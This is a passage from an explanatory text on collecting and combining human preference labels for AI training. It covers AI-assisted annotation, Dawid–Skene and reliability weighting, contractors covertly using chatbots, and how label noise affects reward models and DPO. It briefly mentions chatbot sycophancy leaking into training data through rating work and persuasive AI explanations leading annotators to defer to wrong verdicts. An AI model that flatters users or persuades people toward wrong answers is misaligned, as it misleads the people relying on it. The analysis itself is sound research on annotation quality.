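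Showing people only search results and quotations, without the AI's verdict, worked best. When the verdict was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3% without help to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from 61.5% without help. Useful quotations can lead people to the right answer even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 84–86% when the verdict was right, but lowered it significantly below the control group's when the verdict was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that annotators who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

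The researchers also showed some people two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". The pair of arguments neither helped nor misled these people, perhaps because they ignored it. The pair was twice as long as any other form of help, and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides.

Routing reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set with quotations on the screen and a majority vote, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But some people in the 91.3% group had practised in earlier rounds. In a later round, routing reached 90.3% with practised people who had no help, so practice could explain about half of the two-point gain. By then, quotations made no significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered people's accuracy. Help that benefits new annotators can therefore become useless or harmful as they gain practice.

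### What human effort added to Skywork-Reward-V2

The Chinese company Skywork AI combined human and AI labels on a much larger scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets, many with unreliable labels. Annotators first checked a small "gold" set. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI run any code. They could also consult AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves.

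AI judges labelled a larger "silver" set, which the researchers used to train a reward model. The researchers then tested the model on the gold set and looked for unchecked comparisons similar to the ones it got wrong. If it misjudged answers about tax law, for instance, the next round would include more questions on that subject. The AI judges labelled these new comparisons, with similar human-checked ones in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons.

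The researchers processed the remaining data without annotators. They compared reward models' predictions with the existing labels and had AI judges reconsider many of the disagreements. They kept 26 million comparisons in all. The best reward model they trained on these had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model they tested averaged 73.8, although it was almost nine times as large.

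To find out what the annotators contributed, the researchers repeated one round with different parts of the process missing. Using AI judges alone to select the additional data raised the reward model's score by only 0.1 points, while using people raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-checked examples improved on AI judging alone by 0.9 points. A separate test varied what the annotators had to work with:

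| What annotators could use | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 |
| Also an AI-written guide to judging that comparison | 72.1 |
| Also the full procedure, with search and AI tools | 74.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that human checking is crucial, but unaided people added only 0.4 points. That gain could be due to chance, because the same annotators labelled a different set of comparisons under each condition, and the choice of set alone could change the result by up to 0.6 points. The large gain came from people who had tools and a strict procedure for using them. The test doesn't show how much of this gain came from the search engine, the AI assistants or any extra time people spent.

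The researchers suggest that the limits of the models they used could explain the weak result for AI judges working alone, so newer models may judge better.

### When the person adds information

Suppose an AI gives a verdict of right or wrong, and a person can overrule it. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $c$ the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and $w$ the share of its correct verdicts that the person wrongly overrules. The person changes the accuracy by

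$$\text{gain over the AI alone} = (1-a)\,c - a\,w$$

Someone who accepts every AI verdict has $c = w = 0$ and adds only cost. Someone who often disagrees may also do harm, especially when the AI is usually right.

In the DeepMind data, the AI was right on 60.5% of the uncertain sentences. People who saw the quotations reached the right answer on 64.0% of the sentences it got wrong and the wrong answer on 20.7% of those it got right. Their accuracy was therefore higher than the AI's by 0.395 × 0.640 − 0.605 × 0.207, or about 13 percentage points. On the other sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time. Correcting 64% of its mistakes there would add about 5 points, but overruling 5.3% of its correct verdicts would cancel that gain.

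Assistance can therefore substitute for some expertise, provided it gives people something they can check. For example, a parent shown the dosing table from a painkiller's leaflet can compare it with the chatbot's answer, but one told only "this dose is too high" has to decide whether to trust the AI. Even the table may not be enough if the child has a kidney condition that changes the safe dose. A pharmacist might ask about that, but the parent and the AI could both overlook it. Similarly, DxHF, the interface that splits answers into claims, makes the claims easier to find but doesn't show whether they are true.

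The formula assumes that there is a right answer. When developers want to know which poem people enjoy or which joke offends them, they need the annotator's own reaction. An AI that suggests an answer can only replace some of that information with its own prediction, which the developer could have had without paying anyone. The same information is lost when contractors secretly use a chatbot to do their work, but the developer doesn't know about it.

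## How labels from many annotators are checked and combined

Developers often can't tell which annotators are careful, which are guessing and which have pasted the question into a chatbot. If several people judge the same item, the pattern of their agreement gives some clues, which developers can use to combine the labels into one (aggregation) and to check the annotators.

### Majority voting

The simplest method is to take the most common label. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, and each annotator finds it 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

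$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

More annotators help further, but only if each is right more than half the time:

| Number of annotators | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 55% | Each right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| 3 | 35% | 57% | 78% |
| 5 | 32% | 59% | 84% |
| 9 | 27% | 62% | 90% |

If only 40% of laypeople can spot a wrong drug dose, asking nine of them gives a worse verdict than asking one.

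Voting also helps less when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose every annotator gets the same 20 comparisons in 100 wrong and is right on 87.5% of the others. Each person's accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote reaches only 77% with three annotators and 79% with five, and adding more can't raise it above 80%.

### How many non-experts match an expert

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) tested how far pooling labels from several people could replace expertise. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. Ten people rated each headline on each scale, and all 7,000 ratings cost $2.

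On average, the mean rating of four non-experts tracked the other experts' ratings as closely as a single expert's did. Two non-experts were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and ten were still not enough for fear.

The result is weaker evidence about expertise than it seems. A single expert's emotion ratings had a correlation of only 0.58 with the other experts' average, so the experts' ratings also contained a lot of random error. Recognising sadness in a headline also needs no special knowledge, unlike checking a drug dose.

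The crowd sometimes caught the experts' mistakes. When annotators sorted 177 uses of the word "president" by meaning, their majority label differed from the experts' label only once, on a sentence about the Egyptian president, whom the experts had mistakenly marked as the head of a company.

Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the ratings. On five of the seven scales, the program did better when trained on one non-expert rating per headline than when trained on one expert's ratings. They suggest this was because the non-expert ratings came from several people, so no single person's habits affected the whole set. A developer who can afford only one label per item may therefore get better results by spreading the work among many annotators.

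### Giving better annotators more weight

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. If a developer knows that an annotator is right with probability $a$, and errors are independent, the best weight for that person's vote in a choice between two equally likely answers is

$$w = \log \frac{a}{1-a}$$

An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of $\log 9 = 2.20$, and one who is right 60% of the time gets $\log 1.5 = 0.41$. If one 90% annotator disagrees with two 60% annotators, the weight is 2.20 on one side and 0.81 on the other. The odds are 9 to 1.5², or 4 to 1, in favor of the 90% annotator, whose answer is still 80% likely to be right. An annotator who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

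Snow and colleagues estimated each worker's accuracy from items with known answers and used a slightly fuller version of this formula. The combined labels were more accurate than those from plain voting, by an average of 4.0 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another and 3.4 points when they judged which of two events came first.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

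Known answers are expensive, and for many comparisons nobody has them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on this problem for medical records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient. Their algorithm estimates the labels and the annotators' error rates together:

1. Guess the label of each item, usually by majority vote.
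2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each label is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now using the probabilities instead of firm guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three annotators, Ana, Ben and Carol, judge the same 100 comparisons. All three agree on 45. Ben is outvoted on 21, Carol on 21 and Ana on 13. Ana therefore agrees with the majority 87% of the time, and Ben and Carol each agree with it 79% of the time. If we treat these rates as their accuracies, Ana's answer has only a 32% chance of being right on the 13 comparisons where she is outvoted, so the majority's answer is still the better choice.

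The next round lowers Ben's and Carol's estimated accuracy more than Ana's, and the chance that Ana is right rises to 41%. It passes 50% on the seventh round and eventually settles at 62%, with estimated accuracies of 90% for Ana and 70% for each of the others. The algorithm then chooses Ana's answer on all 13.

The original data already contained evidence for this, since Ben and Carol each agree with Ana on 66 comparisons but with each other on only 58. If they were the accurate ones, they would agree with each other more often than with her.

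The full method also lets an annotator's error rate depend on the true label. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give an example that works well with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Suppose 20% of answers are unsafe. Two annotators call an answer unsafe and a third calls it safe:

| Annotator | Calls unsafe answers unsafe | Calls safe answers unsafe | Label given |
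|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Unsafe |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Unsafe |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Safe |

If the answer is unsafe, the chance of seeing these labels is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. If it is safe, the chance is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80. Allowing for how common each type of answer is, the probability that the answer is unsafe is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.10}{0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.80} = 0.11$$

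The majority label therefore has only an 11% chance of being right. The same calculation gives no weight to someone who calls 90% of answers unsafe without reading them, because that person is equally likely to give a label whether the answer is safe or not. A strict annotator who flags too much can still be informative, since a "safe" label from that person is strong evidence that the answer is safe.

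Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. It cost less than half as much as the conventional approach with trained annotators. Most of the resulting labels had a high estimated certainty, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly. But these estimates assume that annotators make errors independently. Passonneau and Carpenter recall an earlier project in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-recognise names, so no calculation from those labels alone would have recovered the names.

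### Difficult items and pairwise comparisons

Dawid and Skene's model has no place for the difficulty of an item. An annotator who happens to receive the hardest comparisons will disagree with others more often and look less accurate. Whitehill and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty with the formula

$$P(\text{annotator } j \text{ labels item } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_j \beta_i}}$$

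where $\alpha_j$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is. With abilities of 2 and 0.5, two annotators are right 88% and 62% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1. On a very hard item, with an easiness of 0.1, they are right 55% and 51% of the time. A mistake on the easy item is therefore much stronger evidence of low ability. But the worst that difficulty can do to a competent annotator in this formula is to reduce them to guessing. A trap that makes most people choose the wrong answer falls outside the model.

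For pairwise comparisons, a developer can add a reliability parameter $\eta_j$ to the Bradley–Terry model. If $P$ is the probability the ordinary formula gives for preferring output A, then

$$P(\text{annotator } j \text{ chooses A}) = \eta_j P + (1 - \eta_j)(1 - P)$$

A reliability of 1 leaves the formula unchanged, 0.5 means random choice, and 0 means that the annotator systematically reverses their choices.

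Weak preferences and unreliable annotators can look alike in preference data. Cai and Li, who proposed estimating chatbot users' attentiveness from their choices, give the example of a user who picks the stronger model's answer 60% of the time. That user may be fully attentive if the stronger model's answer is better 60% of the time, or only 20% attentive if it is always better. Cai and Li suggest distinguishing the two cases by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen samples.

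Comparisons can also contradict one another. For example, annotators may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For a Chinese benchmark for reward models, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, had different people compare overlapping sets of three answers, then merged any answers that formed a circle into a single tied group. This avoids choosing a winner arbitrarily, but one careless choice can complete a circle and erase several sound judgments, which a method that gives annotators different weights might have kept.

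### More labels per item or more items

With a fixed budget, each repeated label means one fewer new item labelled. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis found in *Get Another Label?* (2008) that labelling every item several times can give a considerable advantage when preparing an item costs money. Repeating labels only for carefully chosen, uncertain items was generally even better.

Collecting several labels per item is much more attractive when items are expensive to prepare. Suppose a label costs $1 and a developer has $6,000. If items are free, the developer can label 6,000 items once or 2,000 items three times. If each item costs $5 to prepare, because an AI agent has to complete a long task first, the choice is between 1,000 items and 750. Raising label accuracy from 70% to 78% then means giving up a quarter of the items instead of two thirds.

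Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar showed in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) that once annotators' accuracy passes a threshold, it is better to label many items once each than fewer items several times. Their method compares each annotator's labels with the predictions of the model being trained, so it can estimate who is reliable even if no two people label the same item.

Evaluation needs a different balance from training. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between an ideal model and one with 30% of its responses randomly altered. In a dataset of possibly toxic comments, one rater per comment was enough to tell the two models apart by how accurately they matched the most common label, but most measures of how people's opinions were distributed needed 10 to 40.

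They also found that developers may need far more labels than a standard calculation suggests. In that dataset, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. The accuracy test needed 500 labels if the calculation ignored this batching, but 2,500 if it accounted for it. An unusually strict rater affects the ratings of all 20 comments, so the ratings contain less independent information than their number suggests.

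### Does reliability weighting improve the trained model?

Two methods from 2026 apply these ideas to language models. In Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, the researchers estimate annotators' reliability while training a model to classify text. For annotator $j$ and a task with $K$ possible labels, they assume

$$P(\text{label}) = \beta_j \times P_{\text{model}}(\text{label}) + (1 - \beta_j) \times \frac{1}{K}$$

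An annotator with $\beta_j = 1$ labels as the model predicts, and one with $\beta_j = 0$ guesses. Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together, so labels from apparent guessers have little effect. The researchers compared this with training on every label as it stood, on majority votes, and on labels combined by Dawid and Skene's algorithm. The table shows accuracy for the smaller of the two models they tested on real crowd labels:

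| Task | Every label (%) | Majority vote (%) | Dawid–Skene (%) | REALM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Opinions in film reviews | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

REALM improved results on the first three tasks but made no real difference on the fourth, where trained raters of similar quality had supplied the labels. A developer would probably see smaller gains than those on the first three tasks, because the researchers kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference labels, whereas an ordinary workforce includes many people in between.

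REALM is most useful when each item has only one label, because voting requires several. With one label per comment, it reached 92.4% on personal attacks, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. But its reliability estimates were poor when there were only two possible labels. In one simulation, it estimated the reliability of an annotator who was right 90% of the time as 0.28, though it still ranked the annotators correctly. Pairwise comparisons may have the same problem, since they usually offer two choices.

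In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) present RGPO, a method that runs Dawid and Skene's algorithm on comparisons labelled "A", "B" or "tie" and drops the probable ties. It then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. With the paper's preferred scaling, a unanimous comparison counts about 1.7 times as much as one that equally reliable annotators decide by three votes to two.

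The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on MultiPref, the dataset with two crowd workers and two experts per comparison. They scored it on two benchmarks with AI judges:

| Training labels | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted vote | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Unweighted vote, least confident labels removed | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Estimated labels, equal weight for each comparison | 37.5 | 45.4 |
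| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

RGPO's gain on these benchmarks is modest, and its cause is unclear. RGPO classified 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for the unweighted vote, so some of the improvement may come from discarding comparisons with close votes rather than from identifying reliable annotators. Removing the least confident labels only partly tests this, because people can be confident and still disagree. A better control would discard as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes.

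Results on HelpSteer2, another dataset in the study, strengthen this doubt. The dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated a label's position in the list as if it identified a person. The DPO model's AlpacaEval score still rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. The researchers argue that scoring differs systematically between positions, but if the method can improve results without annotators' identities, much of its success may come from something other than personal reliability. For a stronger Qwen model trained with DPO on MultiPref, the Arena-Hard score fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

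### Screening, test questions, pay and feedback

Weighting can't recover a correct answer that nobody gave, so developers also try to improve the labels themselves. They can screen annotators with a qualifying test or by checking their earlier work. Screening is especially useful when a few people do most of the labelling, as Snow and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk, because one careless worker can then spoil much of the dataset. But strict screening leaves fewer raters, and in the TED experiment, keeping only the most self-consistent half didn't improve the translations.

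Developers can keep testing annotators by mixing items with known answers into their work. Twenty such items are enough to catch most people who click at random, because someone guessing between two options has less than a 1% chance of getting 16 or more right. Twenty are too few to distinguish annotators of similar accuracy, since even 100 items leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for someone who gets 80% right. Items with undisputed answers also tend to be easy, so they test attention better than judgment.

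Payment rules can encourage annotators to guess the expected answer instead of giving their own judgment. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes workers who guess what the customer wants because they fear losing payment. If a developer refuses to pay for labels that differ from the majority, an annotator who prefers a short answer but expects others to choose the long one earns more by choosing the long one. The labels will then agree more often but contain less information about what annotators prefer.

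The review also reports that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised data. Volunteers choose subjects they know and care about, so this doesn't show that payment lowers quality. A more cautious conclusion is that developers should pay for the time careful work takes, not only for speed or agreement.

Feedback helps most when annotators have misunderstood the task. Discussion can also resolve disagreements, as it did for the two researchers who corrected the factual-consistency labels. Munir and colleagues cite work on hate speech in conflict zones where disagreement reached 71% and discussion among local experts brought out context that a single label couldn't record. But after annotators talk to each other, their errors are no longer independent, and a confident colleague can persuade the others of something false. Developers can guard against this by keeping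 the labels from before the discussion.

### Labels secretly made with AI

Annotators who lack time or interest can have a chatbot do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for doing this. One contractor told Cox that people used chatbots this way "all the time", and another admitted to it, saying, "I just needed a little boost".

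Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and critique possible replies. The project aims partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, but a contractor who asks a chatbot to do the rating may introduce the same sycophancy into the training data.

According to internal documents that Cox obtained, some projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, and other contractors check their work. These reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They must not use AI-detection software, which the documents call unreliable. They also must not explain their suspicions, because that would help people hide their AI use. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said it removes anyone it confirms used AI to complete a task.

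Nobody outside these companies knows how common the practice is, since only the people who were caught were dismissed. Reviewers' methods may also produce false accusations, because some people naturally write repetitively or use a lot of dashes. The methods work mainly on written critiques, since a contractor who copies only a chatbot's choice between two replies leaves no writing to examine.

Statistical checks can make matters worse. In the earlier example, Ana is right 90% of the time. If Ben and Carol now paste every comparison into the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, they would agree with each other on all 100 comparisons and with Ana on 66. Dawid and Skene's algorithm would estimate that Ben and Carol are always right and that Ana is right 66% of the time, so it would give the least weight to the only annotator who judged the comparisons herself.

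Known-answer items work better if developers choose ones that popular chatbots get wrong. An honest annotator may make some of the same mistakes, but someone who repeats nearly all of them is probably copying from a chatbot. Developers would have to replace these items as chatbots improve.

Cox also spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst. The contractor doubted that this mattered, since hundreds of others were rating too, but it can matter a lot for the items concerned. If one of five annotators always chooses the wrong answer and the other four are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 65% of the time, compared with 84% if all five were right 70% of the time. A weighting method could give the saboteur a negative weight and even use those choices to help identify the right answer. However, Passonneau and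 Carpenter warn that with too many such annotators, the algorithm can't distinguish true answers from false ones.

### When annotators want different things

All these methods assume there is a right label to recover. If annotators disagree because they value different things, the methods treat people with unusual values as unreliable and give them less influence than a majority vote would. Munir and colleagues object to treating annotators as "noisy sensors", arguing that majority votes on subjects such as toxicity tend to silence minorities and that disagreement is often worth keeping. This is right for differences in values, but keeping every disagreement would also preserve misclicks, so developers still need checks such as asking the same person twice.

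Training a reward model on everyone's comparisons without a vote doesn't avoid the problem. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied comparisons that depend on "hidden context", such as who the annotator is or which standard they applied. They proved that ordinary preference training on such comparisons combines people's views according to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives.

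Suppose a user asks for a joke about religion, and a chatbot can tell the joke, tell a milder one or refuse. Of 100 annotators, 60 like the original joke best, then the milder one, then the refusal. The other 40 like the milder joke best, then the refusal, then the original. If everyone compares every pair, the results are:

| Reply | Against the original joke | Against the milder joke | Against the refusal | Average |
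|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original joke | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Milder joke | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these comparisons gives the milder joke the highest score, even though 60% of people prefer the original. That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks the milder joke last. But the result depends on which replies the developer included, because the original joke would score highest if the refusal were left out.

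Annotators could also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 people who like the original joke claimed to prefer a refusal to the milder joke, the averages would become 60% for the original, 40% for the milder joke and 50% for the refusal, so the original would win.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. The 60 might barely notice the difference between the jokes, while the original deeply offends the 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each output instead of one number. Developers could then treat a wide range as a sign that an output people like on average may be very bad for some of them.

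Another approach, called jury learning, predicts how different annotators would judge an output and lets the developer choose whose judgments to combine. In one experiment that Munir and colleagues describe, changing who was on the jury changed 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The developer has to choose the jury openly, whereas in a simple majority vote the jury is whoever signed up for the work.

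## How random errors affect the reward model and the trained system

Some labels will still be wrong after screening, voting and weighting. Random mistakes make a reward model learn more slowly. The slowdown is modest when few labels are wrong and grows steeply as the error rate approaches 50%.

### How flips weaken a preference

Suppose careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $P$, and random slips then reverse a share $e$ of the labels. A label favours A if the annotator preferred A and didn't slip, or preferred B and did:

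$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

If $P$ is 75% and slips reverse 30% of labels, then 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 60% of the labels favour A. This reduces A's lead over an even split from 25 points to 10, or 0.4 times its original size. Enough labels would still show that A is better, but the random error in a percentage falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead 0.4 times as large takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels.

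Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, gives the exact figure. Compared with a clean label, a noisy label keeps this share of the information about $P$:

$$(1-2e)^2 \times \frac{P(1-P)}{P_{\text{observed}}(1-P_{\text{observed}})} \;\le\; (1-2e)^2$$

The fraction on the left never exceeds 1, because flips move the preference towards 50%, where $p(1-p)$ is largest. Only evenly matched answers therefore reach the limit of $(1-2e)^2$, and other pairs lose more information. If 90% of careful annotators prefer A, randomly flipping 30% of the labels multiplies the amount of data needed by almost 16.

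| Noise rate | A 75% preference appears as | Information kept, at most | Data needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 100% | 1× |
| 10% | 70% | 64% | 1.6× |
| 20% | 65% | 36% | 2.8× |
| 30% | 60% | 16% | 6.25× |
| 40% | 55% | 4% | 25× |
| 45% | 52.5% | 1% | 100× |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | No amount is enough |

A reward model is rarely trained on the same pair twice, but the calculation still applies. Liu and colleagues show in their survey for statisticians that if a reward model scores an answer by adding up weighted features, fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Every comparison then adds information about the same weights, and flips reduce each contribution by the share above.

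Randomly flipped labels also distort the fitted scores. If 30% of labels are flipped, a true Bradley–Terry gap of 1 between two answers is fitted as 0.37, and a gap of 3 as 0.76. No fitted gap can exceed 0.85, because at least 30% of labels will favour the worse answer. The answers keep their order, but the gaps between them shrink, and the largest gaps shrink most.

### Slips and close calls

The noise rate in this formula counts only slips, but published noise rates usually count every label that differs from a reference answer. If 60% of careful annotators prefer A, 40% of labels will go against the majority even if nobody slips. Those labels correctly record that A is only slightly better. A developer who mistook them for slips would conclude that they needed 25 times as much data.

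*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation of this kind of noise, using 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. Of these, 33.6% differed from the noiseless answer. The results followed the same mathematical trend as with noiseless labels, though a little less closely. The paper's theory predicts that more comparisons are needed for this trend to appear when labels are noisy.

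The share of wrong labels also depends on which answers the developer compares. In a simple model from *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the chance of a correct label rises with the annotator's skill multiplied by the difference in quality between the two answers. With one typical set of values, annotators are right 67% of the time. Doubling either their skill or the spread in quality between answers raises this to 78%. Sampling more varied answers may therefore reduce errors more cheaply than hiring better annotators.

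*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's choices contradicted the programmed reward 60% of the time in one robotics dataset and 55% in another. The paper describes these labels as exceptionally noisy, but random slips alone can't push that rate above 50%. More likely, people in the 60% dataset were judging something other than what the programmed reward measured. If so, collecting more labels would only make the mismatch clearer.

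### Gao and colleagues add noise on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how noise affects the trained system. At Google, they used T5 models, which are now long obsolete. A model with 770 million parameters wrote summaries of Reddit posts or replies in a conversation. Another, with 11 billion, served as the "gold" reward model, whose preferences counted as correct by definition.

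The researchers sampled eight outputs per prompt, grouped them into four pairs, and had the gold model choose the winners. They then corrupted the choices in one of three ways:

- **Random noise** reversed every label with the same probability.
- **Stochastic noise** made mistakes more likely when the gold scores were close, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.
- **Gaussian noise** added a random error to each output's score before comparing the two, which imitates labels from an imperfect reward model.

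The smaller model was trained on the corrupted labels with DPO. Its win rate was the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's output higher than the starting model's.

Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The table above may explain why the win rate falls faster at higher noise levels. Going from 20% to 30% noise divides the available information by 2.25, going from 30% to 40% divides it by 4, and going from 40% to 50% removes the rest. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise, but with completely random labels it made the model worse.

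The three kinds of noise did similar damage when they occurred at the same rate. This is a little surprising, since mistakes about nearly equal outputs should matter less than mistakes about very different ones. The win rate may hide the difference, because it counts a narrow win as much as a wide one.

Gao and colleagues also tried several remedies. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help and sometimes did harm. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent memorisation, clearly made results worse at higher rates. Removing the pairs with the least certain winners worked well against stochastic and Gaussian noise, even though the best setting discarded over half the data. It didn't help against random noise, which affects clear and unclear pairs equally.

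That success is hard to reproduce in practice because the researchers calculated certainty from the gold model's own scores, and a developer with a gold model wouldn't need the noisy labels.

### Why a later experiment found much smaller losses

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained models with DPO on randomly flipped labels in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, but the noise lowered performance far less. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the win rate fell from 84.5% with the original labels to 79.6% with 40% of them flipped. On UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, it fell from 60.3% to 55.5%.

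Part of the explanation is that the researchers stopped at 40% noise, where the steepest losses in the Google experiment began. The two win rates also use different baselines. Gao and colleagues compared the trained model with its own starting point, so a model that had learned nothing would score about 50%. Nishimori and colleagues compared it with reference answers in the dataset. Their starting model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters that could already follow instructions, may have beaten many of those answers before preference training. The results table doesn't include the starting model's score, so the five lost points could be a small or large part of the gain from preference training.

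The original labels were not clean, either. In the Google experiment, the gold model both supplied the labels and graded the results, so the clean labels matched what the test measured. Here, an OpenAI model graded helpfulness, which only partly matched what the original annotators had judged. The unflipped labels were therefore less useful for training, and flipping them did less harm.

According to the formula, 20,000 comparisons with 40% of labels flipped contain at most as much information as 800 of the original comparisons. The model lost only five points, which suggests that it needed few comparisons or gained little from them. Neither experiment supports a general rule about how much a given noise rate lowers quality.

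### A loss function that corrects for flips

If developers know the noise rate, they can change the training formula to allow for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a corrected loss that works both for DPO and for training a reward model. Let $L_A$ be the ordinary loss when the label says that A won, which is $-\log P(A \text{ preferred to } B)$, and let $L_B$ be the loss when it says that B won. For a label that favours A, the corrected loss is

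$$\hat L_A = \frac{(1-e)\,L_A - e\,L_B}{1-2e}$$

and for a label that favours B, the two letters change places. The correction subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label because the label might be wrong.

The corrected loss equals the clean loss on average. Suppose the correct label is A. The training data says A with probability $1-e$ and B with probability $e$, so the average is

$$(1-e)\hat L_A + e\hat L_B = \frac{\left[(1-e)^2 - e^2\right]L_A}{1-2e} = L_A$$

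The terms with $L_B$ cancel, and $(1-e)^2 - e^2$ equals $1-2e$. For example, if the model currently gives A a 73% chance of winning, $L_A$ is 0.31 and $L_B$ is 1.31. At 30% noise, the corrected losses are −0.44 for a label of A and 2.06 for a label of B. Their average, weighted 70 to 30, is 0.31, which equals $L_A$.

The correction doesn't restore the lost information. In the example, the two possible losses are 2.5 points apart instead of 1, so the loss depends more on which label the annotator happened to give. For a simplified policy and a dataset that covers the relevant kinds of answer well, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their guarantee requires about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as much data as with clean labels, the same multiplier as in the table.

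The correction also changes how strongly each label affects training. Ordinary DPO weights a label by the probability the model gives to the opposite result, so pairs the model already predicts correctly have little effect. If the model gives the labelled winner a 90% chance, the weight is 0.1. The correction adds $e/(1-2e)$ to every label's weight, which at 30% noise raises this one to 0.85. Wrong labels get the same increase and push the model in the wrong direction, so the method relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones.

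At this noise rate, the weight never falls below 0.75. If a dataset has only one label per pair, the loss for each pair therefore keeps falling as the gap between its two answers' scores grows, whether or not the label is right. A large network could reduce its loss by memorising the labels, so developers need to stop training early or limit how much training can change the model.

An older alternative, label smoothing, treats every label as, say, 70% one result and 30% the other. This makes the model less confident, but the noise has already shrunk the gaps and smoothing shrinks them again. Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them flipped. A program scored how positive the reviews were, up to 1:

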